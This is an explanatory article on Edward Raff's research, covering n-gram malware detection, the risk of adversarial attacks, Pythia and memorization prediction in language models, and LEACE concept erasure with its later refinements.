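Raff and colleagues called n-grams brittle in 2017 but kept using them. *Zipf-Gramming* describes an n-gram classifier as the only one they have found that is small and fast enough for many uses. Retraining it was difficult. Runs of six to eight bytes work best, but there are 256⁸ (about 1.8 × 10¹⁹) possible runs of eight, and the training data can reach 32 terabytes. They needed a way to find the most common runs without counting every one.

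They used Zipf's law, under which the run at rank k turns up with a probability proportional to 1/k. In a random sample of N runs, the expected difference between the counts for ranks k and l is

(N / H) × (1/k − 1/l)

where H is a constant. This difference grows in proportion to N, while random noise grows only with √N, so the common runs stand out once the sample is large enough. The new program skips most of the data at random and works up to 35 times faster than the team's previous one. The larger training sets this allowed improved AUC on new malware by up to 30%. That is quite a contrast with 2017, when more data made the n-gram model worse on public files, but the two experiments used different data and tests.

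### How much to fear adversarial attacks

Raff's view that researchers exaggerate the danger of adversarial attacks rests partly on experiments with images. *Adversarial Transfer Attacks With Unknown Data and Class Overlap* (Richards, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) considers an attacker who can't examine or query the defender's model. The attacker trains a substitute, finds changes that fool it and hopes they fool the real model too. Richards, Raff and their coauthors varied how much training data and how many categories the attacker and defender shared, and measured how much the attack lowered the defender's accuracy.

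The table shows the correlation between the attack's success and each kind of overlap. A value near 1 means the attack tended to succeed more when overlap was higher, and a negative value means it tended to succeed less.

| Picture set | Shared data | Shared categories |
|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.32 | 0.82 |
| CIFAR-10 | −0.43 | 0.66 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.81 | −0.31 |
| Mini-ImageNet | 0.82 | 0.22 |

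On CIFAR-10, less shared data helped the attacker, and the team couldn't explain why. On the two larger datasets, results also varied more from run to run when the attacker and defender shared few categories, so an attacker with one chance couldn't count on success. Adversarial training, which shows a model attacks while it learns, is normally the best defense, but on Mini-ImageNet it lowered accuracy under attack by up to 5.9 points when the two sides shared few categories. The paper uses malware as a motivating example but doesn't test any.

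In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), with Raff as last author, studied why some attacks carry over to other models. They trained four more copies of each attacked model from different random starting points. If an altered picture also changes the copies' answers, the attack relies on a pattern in the data that all of them learned. If it changes only the original's answer, the attack relies on a quirk of that model, which they call an adversarial bug.

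When the permitted change to a picture was small, a sizable share of successful attacks were bugs, but with larger changes, most used patterns in the data. Bugs were also fragile. The team made a set of attacks designed not to carry over to other models, then flipped, cropped or slightly rotated the pictures. The model went back to the right answer about 86% of the time, compared with less than 5% for ordinary attacks. Bugs are therefore unlikely to be much use to an attacker who has to work with a substitute model.

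Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, turned this kind of doubt into advice for organizations. A robust model is one that is hard to fool, but it usually makes more ordinary mistakes and can cost 100 to 1,000 times as much computing to train. Let A be the normal model's accuracy, p the share of inputs that are attacks and z the accuracy lost by making the model robust. If all mistakes cost the same and training is free, the two models break even when

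z = A × p

If a model is 95% accurate and attacks make up 1% of inputs, a robust alternative is worth having only if its accuracy stays above 94.05%.

The assumption of equal costs matters a great deal. If a successful attack costs 100 times as much as an ordinary mistake, the same cost model would justify giving up about 48 points of accuracy. Raff and colleagues accept that the costs can differ by orders of magnitude, for example when a fraudster moves a loan out of legal reach, but they argue that there are often cheaper ways to make attacks rarer. A company can require a credit card to open an account, retrain its model regularly or have people check a random sample of its decisions. It can also sign its training data cryptographically so that later tampering can be detected.

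They judge attacks by someone who knows everything about the model to be impractical in most cases, because such an attacker usually has easier ways to do harm. For attackers with partial knowledge, they cite a success rate of 33% or less from the 2021 experiments, although Richards and colleagues report 35% in one setting. They rate the likelihood and cost of each kind of attack by their own judgment. They also point to the lack of known malicious attacks, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds because a successful attack may go unnoticed.

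Their case is weakest in Raff's own field. Antivirus companies sell their products to the public, so an attacker can buy a copy and study it. Researchers did this with Cylance's product and learned enough to make malicious files look harmless to its model. Raff and colleagues concede this and call robust models one of the only workable defenses in that situation. They add that malware authors already have simpler ways to disguise a file without machine learning.

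## Memorization and concept erasure with EleutherAI

Raff's main work on language models has been with Stella Biderman, a colleague at Booz Allen. According to Booz Allen's *Making AI Research Transparent and Accessible* (2023), she was a lead scientist at the firm and the executive director of EleutherAI, and the firm let her do her EleutherAI work during working hours. EleutherAI is a nonprofit that trains language models, programs that write by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text, and releases them for anyone to study. Training a model often costs hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars, so most researchers can only study models that others have released.

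Raff co-wrote three papers with EleutherAI researchers in 2023, none as first author. Biderman and Hailey Schoelkopf are equal first authors of *Pythia*, and Raff is one of eleven other authors. The memorization study lists Biderman first and Raff last, a position that often goes to a senior adviser. Nora Belrose of EleutherAI is the first author of *LEACE*. Author order is weak evidence of who did what, so credit for these results belongs to the teams.

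### Pythia

In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) released 16 language models in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). They trained eight models on the Pile, a public collection of English text, and eight on a version without near-duplicates. Within each set of eight, every model was trained on the same text in the same order. The team saved 154 checkpoints (copies from different stages of training) of each model and published a tool that reconstructs the text used to train a model up to any step.

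This makes Pythia unusually good for studying memorization, which here means a language model's verbatim output of text from its training data. Researchers can measure memorization only if they know the training data. To compare a small model with a large one, they need both to have been trained on the same text. To test whether a partly trained model gives early warning of memorization, they need to know how far its training had progressed. Other public model families did not meet all these requirements in 2023. Some of the BLOOM models, for example, had only three partly trained checkpoints, and Cerebras-GPT had none.

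The fixed order also let the team test whether a passage's position in training affects memorization. They expected models to remember later text better, but memorized passages were spread randomly through the training order, at a steady average rate. According to *Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026), later research with better methods overturned that result and confirmed the team's original expectation. The paper argues that researchers should study how training produces a model's behavior instead of patching finished models.

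### Predicting what a model will memorize

In *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models*, Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues (2023) considered an engineer who is about to train a large model on data that includes some private text and wants to find out, using little compute, whether the model will memorize it. The team gave a model 32 tokens (words or pieces of words) from a training passage and let it continue with the most likely token each time. They counted the passage as memorized if the next 32 tokens matched the original exactly. Running all the text through the models at seven stages of training would have taken more compute than the training itself, so the team tested only the first 64 tokens of each 2,048-token passage, about 3% of the text.

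They then used models trained with less compute to predict what the finished 12-billion-parameter (12B) model would memorize. Precision is the share of the predicting model's memorized passages that the 12B model also memorized, and recall is the share of the 12B model's memorized passages that the predicting model also memorized. The last column estimates training compute by multiplying parameters by tokens processed.

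| Predictor | Precision | Recall | Share of full training cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70M, finished | 95.6% | 19.7% | 0.6% |
| 410M, finished | 94.0% | 40.1% | 3% |
| 1.4B, finished | 92.6% | 55.4% | 12% |
| 6.9B, finished | 88.4% | 79.5% | 58% |
| 12B, first checkpoint tested | 91.8% | 50.0% | 16% |
| 12B, fourth checkpoint tested | 91.1% | 71.1% | 58% |
| 12B, last checkpoint before the end | 94.3% | 91.6% | 86% |

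The 12B model memorized nearly everything the smallest model did, but those passages made up less than a fifth of what it memorized. Recall matters most for private text because a miss can lead an engineer to train an expensive model that leaks, while a false alarm wastes only a small test model. If the 12B model memorized 1,000 private passages, a check with the 70M model would miss 803 of them, and even the 6.9B model would miss 205. Fully training the 6.9B model gave better recall than partly training the 12B model with the same compute, but this took 58% of the compute for the full 12B run, more than most engineers would use on a test.

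The team advised engineers to put sensitive text at the start of training so that an early test could cover it. This advice relied on the finding that the order of training text doesn't affect memorization. If models do remember later text better, putting sensitive text first still makes sense because it should directly lower the risk of memorization. But an early test might then overstate that risk, since the model would have read the text more recently than it will have by the end of training.

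An earlier draft gave much higher recall for the checkpoints because of an error in the analysis code. Biderman and colleagues corrected the figures and changed their conclusions to match.

### Memorization research since 2023

In 2026, Biderman and colleagues still described predicting which passages a large model will memorize, without training it in full, as an open problem. Chen, Han and Miyao (2024), in *A Multi-Perspective Analysis of Memorization in Large Language Models*, had trained a separate network to make such predictions for Pythia. It was better at recognizing text that a model wouldn't memorize, which is what engineers most want to know. They also found that even the larger models leave most of their training text unmemorized.

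Signs of memorization can appear very early in training. In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) measured how training updates changed the 1B Pythia model's loss, or prediction error, on each of 128 passages, half of which the finished model had memorized. After about 7% of training, a simple classifier could distinguish the memorized passages from the others with 90.6% accuracy, compared with 84.4% when it used only the loss. Its positive predictions would be less reliable on real training data, where a far smaller share of passages is memorized. If that share were 1% and the classifier made errors at the same rate on both kinds of passage, fewer than one in ten of the passages it flagged would actually be memorized.

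Eichin and colleagues also suggest why repetition matters. When a passage occurs more than five times, updates from other text tend to undo what the model learned from it, so the model retains it only if it is trained on it again. Rarer passages that a model memorizes are mostly unaffected. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) reports that the model Comma correctly continued passages for 50 tokens in 0.9% of attempts when they had occurred once in its training data, and in 48.5% when they had occurred ten or more times. The second figure comes from only 26 prompts.

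The memorization test requires an exact match, so a single wrong token is enough to fail it. Eichin and colleagues couldn't confirm memorization for 10–20% of the passages they sampled from the 2023 data, probably because small numerical differences between computers changed a few tokens.

A model can also complete a passage it never read if the wording is predictable. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues tested this with Wikipedia text and OLMo 2 32B in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026). The model reproduced ten-token endings from text it had never seen about 24% as often as endings from its training data. They recommend comparing every result with similar unseen text before calling it memorization. The Pythia test's 32 tokens should reduce the problem. Newer tests commonly use a 50-token prompt and a 50-token continuation, according to *Estimating near-verbatim extraction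 risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026). Predictable passages may still explain part of the small models' high precision, because models of every size could complete them.

### LEACE

Like MalConv, a language model turns its input into embeddings, or lists of numbers. The embedding of a short biography may reveal the person's gender, for example, and a program that uses it to judge job applicants could then treat women and men differently. Concept erasure edits embeddings so that a chosen feature, such as gender, can no longer be read from them. The third 2023 paper, *LEACE* (short for "least-squares concept erasure"), describes a method that prevents linear classifiers, which multiply each number by a weight and add up the results, from detecting the feature.

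The method relies on a theorem that all classes have the same mean embedding if and only if no linear classifier can achieve a lower average loss than a constant guess under any convex (bowl-shaped) loss. With a convex loss, as the usual training losses are, a linear classifier's average loss on a class is at least as high as its loss at the class's mean. If all the means coincide, the classifier therefore can't do better than giving every input the same answer. If the means differ, shifting the weights slightly toward the difference lowers the usual training loss.

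The theorem doesn't cover plain accuracy. Suppose one class has the values −1, −1 and 2, and the other has 0, 0 and 0. Both means are 0, but a cutoff at −0.5 still sorts five of the six values correctly.

Many edits would make the means equal. LEACE uses the one that changes the embeddings least, measured by the average squared distance:

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Here x is the original embedding and μ is the mean of all embeddings. The calculation has three steps:

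1. Subtract μ and multiply by W, which rescales the data so that it varies equally in every direction. This is called whitening.
2. Apply P, a projection that keeps only the part of the whitened data that correlates with the concept.
3. Multiply by W⁺, which undoes the whitening, and subtract the result from x.

In a simple example, class 0 has points at (−1, −2) and (−1, 0), and class 1 has points at (1, 0) and (1, 2). The class means are (−1, −1) and (1, 1). Earlier methods used an orthogonal projection, which removes each point's component along the line between the means. This makes the classes coincide, with a mean squared change of 2.5. LEACE instead maps (x, y) to (0, y − x), which puts both classes at (0, −1) and (0, 1) with a mean squared change of only 2.0. Here, this is the same as subtracting each class's mean from its points.

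The team tried LEACE on embeddings that BERT, an older language model, produced from short biographies. Afterwards, a linear classifier could guess a person's gender no better than chance. Accuracy at predicting the person's profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. The team also measured the gender gap in true positive rates, the difference between the shares of women and men in a profession whom the classifier identifies correctly. The average gap across professions fell from 0.198 to 0.084. But when the team refitted the profession classifier to the edited embeddings, the gap rose to 0.158, undoing about two-thirds of the improvement.

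### Leaks within groups

A likely reason for the remaining gap is that LEACE equalizes the means of all women and all men, but not those of female and male nurses. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, prove that this conflict is unavoidable whenever the concept and the task are associated. Imagine just two professions with mean embeddings m₁ and m₀, and suppose that women and men in the same profession have the same mean. If a is the share of women in the first profession and b the share of men, the overall means for women and men differ by

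(a − b)(m₁ − m₀)

LEACE makes this difference zero. If a and b are unequal, m₁ must then equal m₀, and a linear classifier can no longer tell the professions apart. An edit that makes the overall means equal must therefore either remove the linear information about profession or leave a gender difference within at least one profession.

He and colleagues found such leaks in chest X-rays. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the private fact was whether the patient had a chest tube. After LEACE, classifiers could still detect the tube among patients with the same diagnosis. Their variant, TC-LEACE, removes the differences within each diagnosis group and leaves any that come from the diagnosis itself. It recovered most of the diagnostic performance lost with LEACE, and leakage within the groups stayed within a margin they had set in advance. TC-LEACE suits cases where people may know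 the diagnosis anyway, but it doesn't help if the diagnosis reveals too much about the private fact.

Another approach is to separate the unwanted concept from the useful information before erasing the concept. In *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, Pont and Garth (2026) report that this raised accuracy for the worst-served group by about 22 points on average, with similar leakage.

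Overlap between two features limits what any linear edit can do. According to *Hidden not Deleted* (2026), if the directions of an unwanted and a useful feature have a cosine similarity of ρ, an orthogonal projection that removes the unwanted feature leaves the useful one with 1 − ρ² of its squared length. At ρ = 0.8, only 36% remains. Another linear map could preserve the useful feature exactly, but it would have to amplify some other part of the embedding, and the amplification grows without limit as ρ approaches 1. LEACE's guarantee still holds because it doesn't cover performance on unrelated tasks.

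### Concept scrubbing

A language model processes text in many layers, and a later layer may reconstruct information that an edit removed from an earlier one. *LEACE* therefore introduced concept scrubbing, which applies the edit at every layer. Each edit changes the input to all later layers, so the program fits and applies the edits in order, starting with the first layer.

Earlier methods did too much damage for this. One removed 360 dimensions from BERT's embeddings without fully erasing part of speech (whether a word is a noun, a verb and so on), while LEACE needed to remove only 17.

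The team used scrubbing to test how much language models rely on part of speech. They measured loss in bits per byte, roughly the number of bits needed to store each byte of text using the model's predictions, so lower is better. As a control, they erased the same number of random directions. The last column shows the loss of a simple predictor based only on token frequency.

| Model | No edit | Random erasure | Part of speech erased | Token frequency only |
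|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 2.66 |

The team concluded that the models rely heavily on part of speech, and the results for LLaMA, a family of models from Meta, support this. The Pythia results are harder to interpret because three of the four models tested did worse than the simple predictor after scrubbing. Removing only grammatical information should leave a model's information about which words are common intact, so the edit probably damaged something else. In early experiments, scrubbing also made the embeddings in some models grow out of control, which the team fixed by blending in part of an orthogonal projection where necessary.

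### Nonlinear traces and retraining

LEACE's guarantee covers only linear classifiers, and only the data used to fit the edit. A nonlinear classifier can still easily separate two classes with the same mean if, for example, one forms a ring around the other. The *LEACE* team suspected that blocking every nonlinear classifier would ruin the embeddings, unless one knew in detail how the data was generated. In the worst case, an embedding could contain the concept in encrypted form.

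*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) presents LEOPARD, a method for removing these nonlinear traces. The user chooses how many dimensions of the embedding to keep, and keeping fewer makes the concept harder to recover. In some settings, classifiers did little better than chance at recovering it. LEOPARD's standard version removes strong linear signals poorly unless it keeps few dimensions, so it can do worse than LEACE on linear signals while doing better on nonlinear ones.

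The LEACE team also wondered whether a network that kept training after an edit would learn to store the concept in nonlinear form. *Privacy-Preserving Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding with In-Loop Concept Erasure* (2026) explains that a network can get around the edit more easily, by moving private information into directions the original edit doesn't touch, where even a linear classifier can find it. Its remedy is to refit LEACE every five passes through the training data.

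### *How Large Language Models Work*

Raff's 2025 book with Farris and Biderman is for readers with no background in machine learning. In 200 pages, it traces how a language model turns a prompt into text, and explains how people build these models and why the models make errors. According to the publisher's description, it gives advice on mistakes in high-stakes uses and on automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. The book also covers the ethical, legal and security issues of language models, and shows how to combine the models with older kinds of machine learning.
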